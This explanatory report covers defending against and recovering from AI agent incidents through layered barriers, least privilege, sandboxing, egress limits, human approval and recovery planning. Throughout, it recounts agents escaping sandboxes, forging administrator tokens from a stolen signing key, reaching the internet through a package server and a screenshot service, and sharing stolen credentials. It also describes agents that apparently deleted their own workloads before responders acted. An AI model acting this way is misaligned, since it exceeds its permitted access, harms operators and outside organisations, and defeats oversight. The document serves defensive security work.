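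OpenAI is building tools that can halt every run of a given evaluation or type of agent, and a system that ends evaluations when nobody responds to an alert. It also plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. If this isn't decided in advance, someone who receives an alert at night may have to find a manager before acting, while the agents keep working.

People also stop examining alerts that are usually harmless. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the requests they receive. In Anthropic's controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their normal requests, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

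The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. But Anthropic has seen a similar problem among its own staff, who sometimes dismissed genuine warnings about faulty training environments as false positives. Adding monitors without adding time to investigate their alerts may make this problem worse.

A monitor can block actions without waiting for a person, but the operator has to accept the consequences of its mistakes. Ending a run after a false alarm might waste more than a day of work in an evaluation like Anthropic's, where agents worked for up to 34 hours. False alarms are less disruptive in auto mode because it blocks one action and lets the agent continue, but this also gives a persistent agent more chances to get past the monitor.

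Some harm happens too quickly for an on-call team to prevent. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, a Hugging Face server first returned internal data to one of OpenAI's agents. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, live credentials from Hugging Face were on the agents' message board. Even if the first alert had come at 04:38, staff could have met OpenAI's 30-minute goal and still received the alert after other agents had the credentials.

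## The case for several independent barriers and for planned recovery

No proof or test can rule out every agent failure in advance, and monitors miss some failures as they happen. An operator can still limit what a failing agent could do and prepare to undo the damage. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes an extreme version of this approach for agents that manage server clusters. The design assumes that an attacker already controls every tool call the agent makes, and relies only on what the surrounding systems would still prevent. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable".

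The surrounding systems also have flaws, so more than one barrier is needed. After its July incident, OpenAI concluded that operators should never assume any single control is fully robust, and should use several independent controls to meet each security goal. Anthropic admitted in August that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

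### How much independence matters

Suppose three barriers stand between an agent and a stranger's mailbox, and each fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Now add a 5 percent chance of an event that disables all three at once, such as the theft of an administrator's password. The chance becomes

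0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent.

Adding a fourth barrier controlled by the same password would barely change this figure, but halving the chance that the password is stolen would reduce it to about 2.6 percent.

Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal that they share a cause of failure. If each of three barriers fails 10 percent of the time and a shared event causes half of those failures, all three fail together about 5 percent of the time. A tester who multiplied the three separate failure rates would get 0.1 percent.

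The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, described layered defences with his "Swiss cheese" model. Each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Reason distinguished the errors of people at the controls from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system long before anything goes wrong. A single latent condition can create the same weakness in several defences.

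This picture fits agents imperfectly, because an attacker or a persistent agent searches for the holes. If three barriers all fail on 0.1 percent of attempts, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A barrier can also lead to more attempts on the next one. When OpenAI's agents could not reach files they needed, they started probing the package server.

### What the barriers shared in 2026

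Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares the year's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and argues that controls that look acceptable separately can together give agents a way out. The clearest example is OpenAI's package server, which supplied software, gave agents something to attack, and stored their messages to one another.

OpenAI had set up the package server partly as a barrier, to keep agents from contacting public software registries directly. On July 9, an agent broke out of its sandbox into the surrounding virtual machine and tried to reach the internet. The sandbox had failed, but the outbound network controls, a second barrier, blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package server. Other agents had been using that route since the previous day, apparently without having to break out of their sandboxes.

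The credential shared by many workloads also weakened two barriers. Agents used it to leave notes for each other without hacking. On June 26, an agent used the credential to obtain a genuine token for renewing access, submitted that token with a forged administrator token, and received a valid administrator token.

OpenAI's decision to test without its usual safeguards removed the request classifiers, the product's instructions and the automatic review of tool calls at once. OpenAI later found that the automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Because OpenAI had turned the safeguards off deliberately, the 5 percent chance of a shared failure does not apply to this case.

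| What the barriers had in common | What it weakened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | Isolation from the internet, and separation between agents |
| One credential for many workloads | Separation between agents, and the server's own access control |
| The decision to test without safeguards | Classifiers, product instructions and review of tool calls |
| A single store of secrets at OpenAI | The package server's keys, and the monitoring tool's sensors |
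| Keys stored in Hugging Face's clusters | The clusters, and the private network protecting its source code |

Hugging Face's private network was a second barrier that should have protected the source code even after agents broke into the clusters. But the agents found a key to the network in one of the clusters, so the first break-in also gave them a way past it.

Companies can share a weak point too. In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real organisations during tests by Irregular, which had also built the exercises in Anthropic's incidents. According to Raftari, Google said that the model guessed a password in one case and used exposed credentials in the other two, and that it stopped each time, but only after getting in. Too little is public about the Gemini incidents to show that they had the same cause as Anthropic's. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026)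 describes another case of unintended internet access, in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used the connection to look for answers on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

### Five barriers for the mail assistant

Least privilege comes first because it determines how much the company can lose if everything else fails. Narasimha recommends granting access for each kind of task instead of for the agent as a whole, with read-only access as the default. When the assistant acts for an employee, it should present a token that names both the assistant and the employee, and the file server should open only files that both are allowed to access. This deals with part of the confused deputy problem, because a junior employee could not use the assistant to open a contract they have no right to see.

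This kind of limit worked at least once in July. According to OpenAI, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained temporary credentials from a Hugging Face server. The credentials let it read information about that server and its workload, but the system refused its requests for the wider cluster's secrets. Other agents found more powerful credentials and got further.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen token is useful. The 14 Hugging Face tokens that an agent found in a public dataset still worked, but probably would not have if they had expired after an hour. Expiry helps less against fast attackers, since stolen Hugging Face credentials reached the agents' message board within 26 minutes. It also helps only if every system enforces it. On July 9, OpenAI's package server issued agents access tokens that were valid for a year.

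A sandbox gives the assistant a place to open attachments and run code. Many sandboxes are containers, which share the operating system's core, the kernel, with the machine they run on, so one kernel flaw can be enough to escape. OpenAI's agents escaped this way on July 19 using a flaw that was already public, and OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code. Narasimha also recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a reused one can carry poisoned files from one user to the next. Anthropic tells outside testers to keep the keys for calling the model outside the sandbox, where an agent cannot read them.

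Egress limits must be outside the agent's reach. On July 19, agents with stolen credentials created load balancers, which direct incoming internet traffic, in OpenAI's cloud account. This may have exposed internal systems to the internet. OpenAI has since added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. It also isolates high-risk workloads at both the sandbox and cluster levels. In the mail assistant's case, the company's outgoing mail server could hold a customer list that the assistant cannot edit, and block files sent to any other outside address.

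The list of permitted destinations also needs care. One of OpenAI's agents used a public screenshot service to load a page containing a script that fetched data from Hugging Face, then read the data from the returned screenshot. Approving the screenshot service as harmless would also have allowed this route.

According to Narasimha, serious harm typically requires a combination of untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate outside or change something. The mail assistant has all three. The company could use one session to read strangers' emails, with no access to company files, and another to send files without reading those emails. This would be a cruder version of the separation in CaMeL.

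The last barrier is a person's approval, for actions that cannot be undone. The joint guidance from six agencies, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, recommends approval where "the cost of error is high", and gives system resets, network egress and the deletion of critical records as examples. The approval request should show the file and recipient as the harness recorded them. If the assistant writes the description, a hijacked assistant can call a contract a price list, and the attack that defeated the model then defeats the approval too.

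The barriers apply to different failures, so the company cannot simply multiply five failure rates together.

| Barrier | A stranger's email asks for a contract | The assistant reads the personnel folder | A thief copies the assistant's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Helps if the employee can't open the contract | Little help, because all staff have access | Limits what the thief can open |
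| Short-lived credentials | No help | No help | End the thief's access when the token expires |
| Sandbox | No help | No help | Helps if it keeps the token out of reach |
| Egress limits | Block the stranger's address | Keep the data inside the company | No help if the thief connects from elsewhere |
| Approval | Helps if the employee reads the request | No help with reading | No help |

Only one of the five barriers helps much with the personnel folder, and that barrier cannot stop the assistant from passing the information to a colleague. The company would do better to find the folder and correct its permissions.

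### What national cybersecurity agencies recommend

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition of the joint guidance, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the mail assistant, which handles customers' letters and contracts. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

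In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), the centre wants companies to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose technical controls. An agent might only make suggestions, act with a person approving each step, or act alone. The centre also advises companies not to rely on the model's built-in safety features, to give each agent its own identity, and to have a kill switch. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

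In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during such tests. The document recommends infrastructure that operators use once and discard, a strict list of permitted network destinations, and a monitored gateway for any necessary connections. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

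The three agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction from its operator or an attacker, and that breaks the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The action doesn't have to affect anyone outside the operator's organization, so the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package server in June was already an incident. Control incidents resemble overreach, and the definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoor. But a company that finds a strange entry in an access log can't tell at first whether somebody corrupted its agent or the agent acted on its own, so it needs a response plan that covers both.

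CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since issued guidance on attacks that use AI, as Eddy (2026) reported on December 3 in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

Several of these agencies helped write more than one of the documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The case for the barriers also rests mainly on reasoning and past incidents, not on trials. Narasimha presents one of the most detailed frameworks but reports no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much it slows agents down.

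### Recovery, step by step

If a failure gets past the barriers, the company has to restore its systems to a state it can trust. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to prepare kill switches, rollback and a way to restore the last known safe state. OpenAI's response in July shows that restoring that state takes a lot of work after an agent is switched off.

| Step | The company with the mail assistant | OpenAI in July 2026 |
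|---|---|---|
| Stop | Suspends the assistant and its scheduled tasks | Ended the evaluation's runs and blocked new ones |
| Preserve records | Copies transcripts, memory and access logs | Kept the package server's storage and files from an outside account |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels the assistant's tokens and every key it could read | Revoked agents' credentials on July 5 |
| Remove altered memory and accounts | Deletes the poisoned invoice note and anything derived from it | Removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents used for messages |
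| Rebuild | Reinstalls the harness from a trusted copy | Started rebuilding the compromised cluster, database and storage |
| Restore | Brings back files and settings from before the change | Allowed models back one workload at a time, under new restrictions |
| Notify | Tells the people whose data the assistant exposed | Told Hugging Face and the package server's developer |

The order matters because agents may destroy evidence. OpenAI's timeline for July 19 lists the deletion of agent-created workloads and storage volumes at 17:11 UTC, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. The agents had apparently started deleting these themselves. Records are safer if the harness sends them to a separate system as the agent works.

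Deleting everything suspicious would also have been a mistake, because the files that OpenAI preserved from the agents' outside storage account linked its investigation to Hugging Face's. Japan AISI warns that an organisation with poor records may also have to suspend far more of its systems than necessary, because it doesn't know how far an incident has spread.

OpenAI's first clean-up, on July 5 and 6, closed only the routes that responders had found, and agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt server went online. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore list verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work as a separate practice.

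The events that followed show why cancelling accounts and tokens may not be enough.

1. On July 13, agents ran their own code on the package server and stole its signing key, which the server used to mark tokens as genuine. With this key, they forged an administrator token.
2. The encrypted key, the means of decrypting it and code for forging tokens remained in a part of the server's cache that anyone in the environment could read without logging in.
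3. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found this material. They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which the server accepted.

These agents did not need a hidden program on the server, because they could make new credentials at any time. The incident shows that access can outlast the agents that gained it and pass to another model. It was not a failure of OpenAI's main clean-up, which took place the next day. If responders had removed the 22 accounts but kept the same signing key, any agent with a copy of it could have created another account. On July 20, OpenAI blocked agents' access to the package server, and it later removed the server from that environment.

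By July 23, OpenAI teams had reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of research models and locked the weights. On July 29, the company found another saved version from the same family still in light use and shut it down. It moved the affected weights to restricted storage, deleted other copies and began replacing the encryption keys. A company that uses a supplier's model can't secure the weights itself, but it can make sure that no department is still running the same agent with the same tokens.

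Poisoned memory is harder to clean up because an agent may have reused it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that a single success proves an attack is possible, but proof of recovery has to cover every place where the same influence could take effect again. They collected 683 papers for their survey and found little evidence on repairing anything derived from a bad memory entry, or on testing an agent after it starts adapting again.

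In the invoice example, the mail assistant might have copied the attacker's address into a template or into a summary of the employee's preferences. Deleting the original note would leave those copies in place, and handling a few test invoices correctly would not prove that they were gone.

Rebuilding a machine removes the changes responders have missed as well as those they have found, but only if the installation files and the tools that install them are clean. Restoring data likewise requires a clean copy. At WorkOS, five days passed between the first known access and its discovery. If that agent had been altering records, the company would have needed a copy at least five days old, and would have had to re-enter or check all the legitimate changes made since.

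### Altered data and disclosed data

If the assistant changes an invoice, the company can restore the old version from a backup. A backup cannot undo a disclosure, because somebody else then controls a copy. If the assistant sends a colleague's medical certificate to a stranger, for example, the company can ask the stranger to delete it but cannot check that no copy remains.

Credentials are a partial exception, because the company can make a disclosed password useless by changing it, which it can't do with a diagnosis or a date of birth.

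A company can still restore altered data from an earlier backup weeks after the change, but a barrier against disclosure has to work before the data leaves. For an accounts ledger, frequent backups that the company has practised restoring may give the most protection. Backups don't prevent disclosure of the personnel folder, so there the company should focus on keeping the assistant out of the folder and limiting where the data can go.

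Altered data can also have effects that a backup won't undo. If an agent puts a wrong figure in a price list and staff use it for a month, restoring the list won't withdraw the quotes already sent to customers. The backup must also be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could delete it along with the original.

### Actions that an agent can undo

Some designs make more of an agent's actions reversible. Narasimha recommends that agents submit changes as pull requests, so that people can review the changes before they take effect and use the recorded history to reverse them later. *AGENTWARD*, the prototype that checks changes to an agent's memory, marks points an operator can return to. The mail assistant could move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, and wait ten minutes before sending messages.

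When an action cannot be exactly reversed, a compensating action may reduce the damage. For example, the company can cancel a mistaken invoice with a credit note, which corrects the accounts even though the customer has seen the invoice. The company has no equivalent remedy after a contract has been disclosed.

Even a proposed change can have effects before anyone approves it. Hugging Face never adopted the change that one of OpenAI's agents proposed, but the agent's code still contacted an outside address during automatic testing. An operator who wants proposed changes to be harmless has to check what other systems do when they receive one.

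Long runs are harder to reverse than single actions. If each of 100 actions has an independent 99 percent chance of being reversible, the operator has only a 37 percent chance of being able to reverse the whole run. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, warns that an agent may follow one wrong decision with further actions that make the situation worse. For example, an agent that keeps restarting a failing service may interrupt other services that depend on it. Narasimha proposes limits on how quickly an agent can act and how much it can spend, with automatic cut-offs when something looks wrong. These limits reduce the number of actions that may later have to be reversed.

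Delaying an assistant's outgoing messages helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. With a ten-minute delay, an employee who has just asked the assistant to send a price list might spot the wrong attachment. But a hijacked assistant could send a contract at three in the morning, when nobody is checking.

### Costs, lost usefulness and new flaws

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of the effort and disruption involved. From April, it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. After the July disclosures, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The spring work still did not adequately cover evaluations, especially those that other companies ran, so even a large investment in barriers can leave overlooked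 environments unprotected.

A small company can't reassign 150 engineers, but some barriers cost much less. It could give the mail assistant a token with narrower permissions and a list of permitted addresses without buying separate servers. Someone would have to keep the list current, or new customers would wait for their files.

Those waits are part of a wider conflict between safety and usefulness. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs trying to stop agents with too much access from causing unintended harm. If restrictions are too tight, employees may send files by hand or connect their mail to an assistant that the company doesn't control. Restrictions can also make a task impossible, and impossible tasks contributed to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every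 exercise is solvable. An office assistant similarly needs an accepted way to report that it is blocked.

Approval requests can wear people out until they agree to almost anything. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, approval failed to stop 86.4 percent of clearly dangerous commands. If a company with two independent barriers that each fail 10 percent of the time added approval as a third independent barrier, the chance that every barrier fails would fall only from 1 percent to about 0.86 percent. Adding an automatic barrier that fails 10 percent of the time instead would reduce it to 0.1 percent.

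Asking the employee for approval less often could make each request more effective. If the assistant sends 40 messages a day and 38 go to known customers with files meant for customers, it could ask the employee to approve only the other two. The company would then depend on the rule that identifies those two, and a message that the rule missed would bypass both the automatic check and the employee's approval.

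Additional barriers can also introduce flaws. Suppose three independent barriers fail together 0.1 percent of the time, and a fourth would reduce this to 0.01 percent. If the fourth barrier's software has a 1 percent chance of opening a route around all the others, the total risk rises to about 1 percent, ten times what it was with three barriers. OpenAI's package server, which was partly meant as a barrier, introduced such a flaw.

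Testing the whole arrangement can reveal some of these routes. Anthropic advises partners to have the model try to escape its sandbox before an evaluation, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using AI for such tests only where actions outside the permitted scope could not harm critical systems.

Removing a component can be safer than guarding it. For example, removing a package server prevents an agent from escaping through it, but someone must then install the software the agent needs before the run begins.
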